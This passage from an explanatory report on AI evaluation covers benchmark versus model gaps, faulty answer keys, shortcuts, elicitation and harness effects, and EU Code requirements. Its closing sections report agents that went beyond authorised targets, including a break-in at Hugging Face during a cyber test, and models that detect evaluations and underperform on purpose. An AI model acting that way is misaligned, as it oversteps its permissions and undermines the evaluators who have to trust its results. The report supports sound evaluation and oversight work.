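$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

In the invented benchmark used earlier to explain the scores, the time-of-day concept had activations of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 on three items, which gives an $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of about 2.3. For a model with 50% accuracy, the score of such a concept would have a standard deviation of about 0.33 from luck alone. The concept's score of 0.20 was 0.30 below the model's average, which is less than one standard deviation, so it was not good evidence of a gap.

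Luck can affect a ranking even when every concept has at least 50 items, the minimum that Bohacek and colleagues set for some of their lists. If all 45,199 concepts were equally active on 50 items each, and the model had an even chance on every item, we would expect about two concepts to score 22% or less. Those two would be at the bottom of the list, where people look for weaknesses. An evaluator can guard against this by ranking the concepts on one half of the items and rescoring the worst ones on the other half. It would also help to shuffle the item scores within each benchmark and count the gaps again. If the shuffled scores produced 6,000 gaps and the real ones 8,000, chance could explain most of the total.

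### Wrong answer keys

Models also lose points for correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people checked before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the models or the dataset caused the remaining failures. Its reviewers examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject working solutions.

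That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, so the faulty tests could account for up to 86% of its failures. For a model that scores 40% and fails 300 tasks, the maximum is 27%. These are upper limits, because models sometimes pass a faulty task, but they show that benchmark errors can account for a larger share of a model's apparent weaknesses as models improve.

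Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI had recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). OpenAI later estimated in its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes this to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which left some of them too strict, too vague or misleading when used as a test.

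Errors in an answer key are most likely to create a false model gap when they cluster around one concept. London is nine hours behind Tokyo in winter but eight in summer, because Britain changes its clocks and Japan doesn't. A key that always adds nine hours would mark correct answers wrong for dates in about seven months of the year. Models would score low on time differences, and a better model would not score higher.

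An audit can introduce its own bias. OpenAI's reviewers looked at tasks that models often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions but a poor way to find tests that accept bad ones. If auditors correct the answer key only on items the model got wrong, its score can rise but not fall. A fair audit therefore also includes a sample of the items the model passed.

### Shortcuts

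Some of the items a model passes may not require the ability. Psychologists call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for such cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct option, mostly from counts of single words and word pairs in the question. Such a classifier cannot reason about law or space, so it should do no better than chance on a well-controlled benchmark.

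They measured its success with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the classifier's accuracy and $P_e$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. With two equally common options, an accuracy of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. The classifiers exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. They exceeded 0.6 on SpaceNLI, which tests spatial reasoning, and on a legal test about which companies would lobby on a bill.

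Pacchiardi and colleagues then checked whether 44 language models did better on the questions that the classifiers had predicted correctly. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on them, but the p-values were between 0.05 and 0.10 after correcting for tests on eleven model families. The predictable questions may also have been easier for other reasons, and the researchers call the finding inconclusive. It is better evidence about the benchmarks than about the models, which are now old.

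The Decoder reports a more recent case in programming. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes to the code). Training on published solutions has a similar effect, and OpenAI gave it as the second reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified.

A shortcut can hide both gaps at once. The benchmark has not tested the ability, and the model may lack it, but coverage looks adequate because the items activate the concept, and performance looks good because the model passes them. Suppose every question about time differences asks for the time in a city east of London. A model that always adds hours would get the direction right without representing which city is ahead. Including as many cities to the west would expose the shortcut. Experimenters call this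 counterbalancing, and Pacchiardi and colleagues want benchmark designers to do it routinely.

### Concepts that appear only in replies

Reading activations only from the benchmark items, and not from the model's replies, distorts performance scores as well as coverage, because a model often makes its mistake while working towards an answer. For example, if a model correctly sets up the sum in a word problem about socks but then adds wrongly, the error lowers the scores of the concepts in the question, including socks. It doesn't change the score of the plus sign, because the question doesn't contain one.

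One of the best concepts for DeepSeek's model was labeled as the word "Alternatively" introducing a new step in a math solution. The model's own reasoning probably contains many such steps, but few benchmark questions do. Yet the feature was active on at least 50 items, so it probably responds to something in the questions that its label doesn't describe.

Reading the replies as well solves part of the problem but creates another, because a reply depends partly on whether the model succeeded or failed. A feature for apologies might be active mainly after the model has made a mistake, so its low score would result from other weaknesses. The Chatbot Arena analysis included replies, and one of Llama's worst concepts was "Password-related security discussions and requests". Llama may have given bad advice about passwords, or it may have properly refused to help someone get into another person's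 account and lost the vote because the user preferred an answer that complied. Separate scores for questions and replies would make such cases easier to recognise, though someone would still have to read the conversations.

### Untested concepts can become weaknesses

People also confuse the two gaps because a benchmark gap can lead to a model gap. Developers choose training data and compare versions of a model partly by benchmark scores. If no benchmark tests a concept, they may not notice that a model is weak on it, and they gain little by fixing the weakness if they do. Bohacek and colleagues suggest that benchmark gaps produce model gaps in this way. In their example, MMLU rewards recalling facts but not declining to answer when unsure, so a model tuned for it may improve at recall but remain poor at knowing when to decline. OpenAI warns that faulty tests can also affect research priorities.

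The mechanism is plausible, but the feature scores are weak evidence for it. In Llama's results, concepts about rejecting requests had both low coverage and low performance, as we would expect if neglect in testing had led to neglect in training. However, low-coverage concepts tend to be active on few items, and scores based on few items are more often extreme. So some concepts would have both very low coverage and very low performance even if testing had no influence on training. A better test would follow successive models after a new benchmark for a concept became popular. If developers had neglected the concept for lack of a test, later models should improve on it, including on unpublished questions. Improvement only on the published questions would suggest that the models had learned the benchmark.

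The same risk applies to the procedure that Bohacek and colleagues recommend to developers, which is to add benchmarks for the missing concepts, train the model on its weak concepts, and repeat the analysis until both look satisfactory. The final check needs a separate set of items. Otherwise the scores may improve because the training material resembles the test.

### The foreign-name test

Bohacek and colleagues tried to confirm one model gap with an experiment, which they call causal validation. Qwen3-4B had a low performance score for the concept "Foreign languages, names". They wrote a LogicBench-style logic problem with two protagonists and ran it ten times with the protagonists unnamed and ten times with them named "Omar" and "Mahmoud". Qwen solved it in eight of the ten unnamed runs and three of the ten named runs.

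This is a better kind of evidence than the concept's score because both versions contain the same logical problem, so the hard-question confound cannot explain the difference. But the difference may be due to chance. Given that eleven of the 20 runs succeeded, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.07 for a split at least this uneven if the names had no effect.

More runs of the same prompt would measure only how Qwen responds to one problem, and small changes in wording can alter a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the concept. The experiment also had no version with familiar names such as "Tom" and "James". Without one, the gap could come from difficulty keeping track of any two named people, rather than from foreign names. Finally, the researchers changed the text and not the feature, so even a clear result would not show that this feature contributes to the error.

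A stronger test would use perhaps 100 logic problems, each in four versions: without names, with familiar English names, with Arabic names, and with invented names such as "Blick" and "Dax". If Qwen did equally badly on all the named versions, the difficulty would lie in tracking names. If it did as badly with invented names as with Arabic ones, unfamiliarity would be a better explanation than foreignness. The evaluator would compare the versions problem by problem. Suppose Qwen solved 18 problems only with the English names and six only with the Arabic ones, and the other 76 came out the same both ways. If the names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Researchers could then test the feature's role by removing it and seeing whether the difference between the versions disappeared.

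### A diagnostic order

Checking the items before the model makes sense because reading questions takes less work than training probes. The later tests also depend on the earlier ones, since a probe trained on wrong answers learns to predict them. The example below applies seven steps to the concept of time differences between cities. Its numbers are invented, but suspecting a gap there is realistic, because concepts related to time were among the worst for both Llama and Qwen.

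**The evaluator looks for items** by starting with the questions that most strongly activate the relevant features, then searching the benchmarks for city names and words such as "time zone" and reading the results. Only three questions in the whole suite require a time difference, and the model got all three wrong. Three wrong answers could easily be chance, so for now this is a benchmark gap. The evaluator writes 200 new questions with different cities, dates and directions. Bohacek and colleagues suggest having a language model generate such items from the features' labels. This saves work, but if the generator doesn't account for summer time, the answer key will contain errors.

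To audit the questions, a second person answers them without seeing the key and finds 20 where the key is wrong or the question omits a date it needs. The evaluator removes these. The model answers 72 of the remaining 180 (40%) correctly. A simple word-count classifier cannot predict the answers, so there is no obvious shortcut.

To match the difficulty, the evaluator compares this 40% score with the model's score on other clock questions that take the same number of steps, such as when a nine-hour flight will land if the clocks do not change. The model solves 85% of those, so general trouble with clock times cannot explain the lower score.

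One way to tell the two gaps apart is to write minimal pairs, which are pairs of items that differ only in the point under test. Each of the 180 questions gets a partner that states the time difference, for example: "It is noon in London, and Tokyo is nine hours ahead. What time is it in Tokyo?" The model solves 160 of the partners. In four pairs it succeeds only when the question leaves out the difference, and in 92 only when the question states it. In those 92 pairs, the model can do the calculation but fails the original question because it does not supply the difference itself.

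The evaluator now checks whether the model represents the right time difference for the 108 questions it failed. She trains a probe on other cities and uses it to predict the difference from the model's activations, with controls for likely shortcuts. As a behavioural check, she also has the model complete sentences such as "Tokyo is ahead of London by". Both methods give the right difference on 70 of the questions and a wrong one on the other 38.

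The evaluator can also vary the elicitation by asking the failed questions again with a reworded prompt, with time to think, and with worked examples about other cities. Suppose that thinking corrects 63 of the 70 questions where the difference was readable and five of the other 38. Thinking then helps mostly where the probe was right, so the two results support each other. If none of these conditions had helped, the evaluator could lightly fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples that should leave out the cities in the test. Practice with Paris and New York cannot directly teach a model the time in Tokyo, so an improvement on Tokyo would have to draw on something the model already represented.

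Of the errors, the 63 that the model corrected with thinking are probably unapplied representations. The 33 where it gave a wrong difference and did not recover fit a partial representation if it gets the direction right or comes close, or a missing fact if it seems to be guessing. The remaining twelve are unclear. The concept started as a benchmark gap, and testing it with good questions showed a model gap of more than one form.

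Other results would have led to other diagnoses:

| Step | Different result | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Look for items | The suite has many varied questions and the model passes them | No gap, unless there is a shortcut |
| Audit them | The score becomes normal once the key is correct | A faulty benchmark and no model gap |
| Match the difficulty | The model does equally badly on other clock questions | A broader weakness in clock arithmetic |
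| Write minimal pairs | Stating the difference does not help | A weakness in using the difference, not in recalling it |
| Check the representation | Neither method finds the right difference on failed questions | A partial representation or an absent concept |
| Vary the elicitation | Rewording the question corrects nearly every error | An unapplied representation that depends on the wording |

### Results that remain ambiguous

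If the probe and the behavioural check both find nothing, and no elicitation helps, the model may lack the information or represent it in a form these methods miss. In practice, either explanation means that the model cannot do the task under any condition the evaluator has tried. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model lacks the concept.

When an answer can be worked out, a model that gets it right only after thinking may have derived it rather than recalled it. A model that does not recall Tokyo's time difference from UTC might know the city's longitude, divide by 15 degrees for each hour, and arrive at about nine. It would lack the specific fact but know enough to derive it, and one could reasonably call this either a partial representation or an unapplied one. Reading the model's reasoning may help, if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Testing the model on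 places whose official time does not follow their longitude would help more. Western China, for example, uses Beijing time, so a calculation from longitude would be wrong by about two hours.

A large improvement after fine-tuning on a few examples suggests that the model already had most of what it needed, while a slow improvement over thousands suggests that training taught it something new. There is no natural boundary between the two cases. One check is to leave the tested facts out of the training data, so that training does not teach them directly. This works for time differences, which are separate facts, but is harder for a skill such as polite refusal, where almost any example teaches part of the skill.

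Reviewers also have no agreed standard for which requests a model should refuse, so a low score on refusals may reflect a difference in policy. Neither a probe nor a minimal pair can settle which policy is right, but the evaluator can report the score under each one. A model might also underperform deliberately, and its errors could then look like those of a model that represents the information but cannot use it.

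## How do the two gaps limit claims about what a model can do?

A benchmark gap leaves part of a model's ability unmeasured. A model gap comes with a low score that may not hold under other conditions.

### Inferences from an untested concept

A score says nothing directly about a concept that the benchmark doesn't test. Suppose a company wants to know how often a model would complete its programming tasks, a fifth of which involve computer security. Its benchmark, like SWE-Bench, has almost no security items, and the model solves 80% of the rest. If $u$ is the untested share of the work and $s$ is the score on the tested share, the model's success rate $r$ across all the work must satisfy

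$$(1-u)\,s \;\le\; r \;\le\; (1-u)\,s + u.$$

Here the rate could be anywhere from 64% to 84%. Adding more items of the same kind would make $s$ more precise, but the range would still be 20 points wide. The company might guess that a model that programs well is also good at security, but that assumes the two skills are correlated in language models, which the benchmark cannot test.

Knowing that the model represents security concepts doesn't narrow the range either, since a model may recognise that code concerns password storage and miss the flaw in it. The representation is still a good reason to write security items, because a model that lacked the concept would probably fail them without help.

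### Inferences from a failed test

With a model gap, the low score can be an accurate description of how the model performs now and still be a poor upper limit on what it can do. The best result so far is only a lower limit, which further conditions may raise. (The best of many noisy results is usually too high, though, so the evaluator should retest the winning prompt on new items.)

How much a model can improve depends partly on the form of the gap. A better prompt, more thinking or light fine-tuning may help a model use information that it represents but doesn't apply. Thinking, for example, helped models recall many facts that they had previously failed to recall. But no intervention corrected most of the hazards that Qwen missed in patient messages.

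A partial representation gives less reason to expect a quick gain, because better prompting cannot bring out information the model lacks. Someone has to supply it through training or a tool, which can also be easy. A model that lacks information about which of two cities is ahead can look it up with a search engine, so the weakness limits the model on its own more than a product built around it.

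### Reliability and danger

It is wrong to call a model reliable if it does worse than claimed in the conditions where people will use it. Information that the model represents but does not use does not help them. If a scheduling service sends people to meetings at the wrong hour, the result is equally bad whether its model lacks information about the time difference or fails to apply it.

A person who says that a model lacks a dangerous capability is mistaken if it does better than claimed. The conditions that matter here are the best ones that a determined user could arrange, and a low success rate may be enough to cause harm. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 50 times to break into a test system and it fails every time. With 95% confidence, its success rate under those conditions is below

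$$1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%.$$

A product that works 5% of the time would be useless to most customers, but an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. The 5.8% limit also applies only to the conditions tested, so a better prompt could raise the true rate above it.

| Finding | Claim that the model is reliable | Claim that it lacks a dangerous capability |
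|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gap | Unsupported until someone tests the concept | Unsupported until someone tests the concept |
| Model gap (unapplied representation) | Wrong for the tested conditions, though better elicitation may help | Weak, because the information may come into use |
| Model gap (partial representation) | Wrong for the tested conditions, with less hope of a quick gain | Somewhat stronger, if nobody can easily supply what is missing |
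| Good score on a fair sample | Supported for similar tasks and conditions | Wrong |

Developers have the wrong incentives when deciding how strongly to elicit a model's capabilities. Strong elicitation gives them impressive scores to advertise, while weak elicitation makes it easier to conclude that a model is safe to release.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A recent result shows how much a score can depend on test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a model has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan its moves. The harness, the software that connects the model to the game, determines what the model can remember between turns. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

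With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, which are features that OpenAI designed for its models. The scores also depended on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter harness |
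|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are each harness's best result, and they come from different effort levels. The harnesses differed by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. An evaluator who had tried only the standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 99.9% with the other harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000, so higher spending does not explain the better score.

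OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has a commercial interest in settings that favour its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra showed a similar effect.

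Astra's two scores suit different purposes. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. The adapter score is a better guide to products that keep a model's reasoning, and because it is higher, it is also the relevant score for establishing a limit on what Astra can do. Comparing one model's adapter score with another's standard score is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

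The difference between the harnesses shows that performance depends on the test conditions, but it isn't evidence about an internal representation, because ARC Prize compared scores, not activations. The standard harness may also have removed information the model needed. If Astra worked out a rule on one turn and left it out of its notes, the rule might not have been in its activations on the next turn. The failure would then not be a case of representing a rule without using it, though it might show that Astra is weak at taking notes.

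Even a score of 99.9% leaves benchmark gaps. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world, and says it is not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. The result provides little evidence about performance on tasks where the goal is open to dispute.

### Inferring capabilities from many scores

Models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, so statistics might help estimate abilities that haven't been tested directly. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to infer broad capabilities from the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. The rank correlation between two groups averaged 0.64, but ranged from 0.93 for two tasks about reading attributes from lists to 0.11 for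 a sports task and one called "Web of lies".

The method treats each score as the result of a few underlying capabilities plus error. In simplified form, the score of model $j$ on task $i$ is

$$b_{ij} = \sum_k l_{ik} f_{jk} + e_{ij}, \qquad f_{jk} = w_k \log n_j + \varepsilon_{jk}.$$

Here $f_{jk}$ is the model's level of capability $k$, and $l_{ik}$ is how much the task depends on that capability. In the second equation, each capability can grow with the model's number of parameters, $n_j$, but models of the same size can still differ. Kearns first transforms the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve between the score expected from guessing and 100%.

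Without parameter counts or the S-shaped curve, the method found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a proxy for model size. The full version found three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. They roughly correspond to counting and simple parsing, reasoning that needs some common sense, and keeping track of several steps. Kearns says that including model size removed the dominant factor, but a version with only the S-shaped curve produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to explain most of the change.

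To test the method, Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the model's score on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The advantage over the rival method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task on sequences of events.

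This still doesn't predict performance on an untested concept. Kearns used the lowest 80% of the models' scores on the missing task to estimate how strongly it depended on each capability, and predicted only the top 20%. When no benchmark tests a concept, there are no scores from which to estimate these weights, $l_{ik}$. An evaluator could guess them from similar tasks, but the prediction would then depend mainly on the guess. The method is better suited to a concept that evaluators have tested on many models but not yet on the newest one.

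The inferred capabilities also depend on the test conditions. In Kearns's data, each model's answer was the multiple-choice letter to which it gave the highest probability. A model that needed to write out its reasoning first would get a low score, and so a low inferred capability. Because the method relies on patterns that thousands of models share, a weakness peculiar to one model would largely end up in the error term. Kearns acknowledges that the format limits the results and that the method doesn't show that the capabilities cause the scores.

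### What the EU Code asks of evaluators

Regulators have started to address both coverage and elicitation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers whose models pose systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the European market or society as a whole. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for such models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

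The Code organises coverage by risk. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's capabilities. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring a search for benchmark gaps. Developers must also ensure that results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. However, the provisions on evaluation set no minimum level of coverage and prescribe no way to measure it.

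The Code is more specific about elicitation, requiring developers to use methods that are at least state of the art to reduce the risk that a test understates the model's capabilities, including when the model underperforms deliberately. The methods it mentions include fine-tuning, tools, better prompts and more computing time during the test. Elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could achieve, which suits claims about danger. It must also match the conditions in which the developer expects people to use the model, which is the right standard for claims about usefulness.

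Because good elicitation may not be enough, the Code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for under-elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Under the Code, evaluators should also have enough time (at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods) and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score.

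Both gaps make one exemption from independent external evaluation vulnerable. A developer need not arrange such evaluations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. This is judged partly by whether the new model scores no higher than the old one, apart from negligible differences, on a set of light-weight benchmarks. If those benchmarks omit a dangerous skill, or test it with weak elicitation, a more dangerous model could still pass. The European Commission also requires, among other things, that the developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm and knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. These conditions help with dangers that someone has thought of, which may not include those from an untested skill.

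### What developers report

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the elicitation reported by eight developers with what the Code requires. The practices it records include flexible limits on how much text a model may use in cyber evaluations, and pass@5 results in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so a model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 67%. This measure makes sense if a misuser can keep trying, but it would greatly exaggerate how far a customer could rely on a single answer. The comparison covers models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may not describe current practice.

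Developers sometimes write a new test only after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber evaluation. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test it built with this incident in mind. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra did so in none. The test measures what a model tends to do, not what it can do, but a result of 0% has the same limits as a failed capability test, because it doesn't rule out the behaviour on other tasks or under other conditions.

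Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI with more than 100 experts. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). An evaluation gap is broader than a benchmark gap, because a test can predict badly even when it covers the right concepts, for example if its conditions differ from those of real use.

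According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit. If a model deliberately gives wrong answers in a test, its activations might still contain the right ones. A better prompt would not necessarily get the model to give them, so evidence from inside the model could be particularly useful here.

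### Access to activations

Some developers can judge coverage from internal features. Bohacek and colleagues did most of their work at Google DeepMind, though Bohacek analyzed the Llama models at Stanford. Alibaba's Qwen team built the feature footprints in *Qwen-Scope*. But both are research projects, and the published methods don't show that either company uses them to choose which tests to run before releasing a model.

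Outside researchers need different access for each gap. They can find candidate concepts that a benchmark omits by running its items through an open model and examining that model's features, provided they can obtain the items. They usually need a closed model's own activations to show that it represents one of those concepts, or that it holds the right information on questions it fails. Most outsiders can only send the closed model text and read its output, although a behavioural test like the one for encoded facts can provide some evidence.

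The Code could change this for official evaluators. It says evaluation teams, including independent external ones, should have adequate access to a model, including its activations "as appropriate", which leaves developers considerable discretion. A separate provision on monitoring after release gives external evaluators access to the model, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards, but doesn't mention activations.

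Developers have legitimate reasons to be cautious about deeper access, which can give an attacker more opportunities to tamper with a model, copy how it works or steal its parameters. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) has drawn up a matrix of the risks of third-party access. As a compromise, outsiders could send their analysis code to the developer, which would run it on its own machines and return only summary results, such as a probe's accuracy on the failed items. The outsiders would have to trust that the developer ran the code on the right model.

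Internal evidence can point to untested concepts that nobody thought to list, and to failures that better elicitation might reverse. The main argument against relying on it is that it can give false reassurance. SAEs missed nearly all the rare features in artificial data, and knowledge of how to build a particular weapon is probably rare in training text, so an SAE might well have no feature for it. An analysis based on that SAE could then show that a benchmark covers every concept in the SAE's dictionary well, even though the benchmark omits the most important concept.

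Internal evidence is therefore safer as a reason to add tests than to drop them. If a probe finds dangerous information on questions that a model fails, the developer should try harder to elicit it and allow a larger safety margin. If the probe finds nothing, the developer should still run the planned tests, including fine-tuning, since someone misusing the model may be able to teach it what it lacks.
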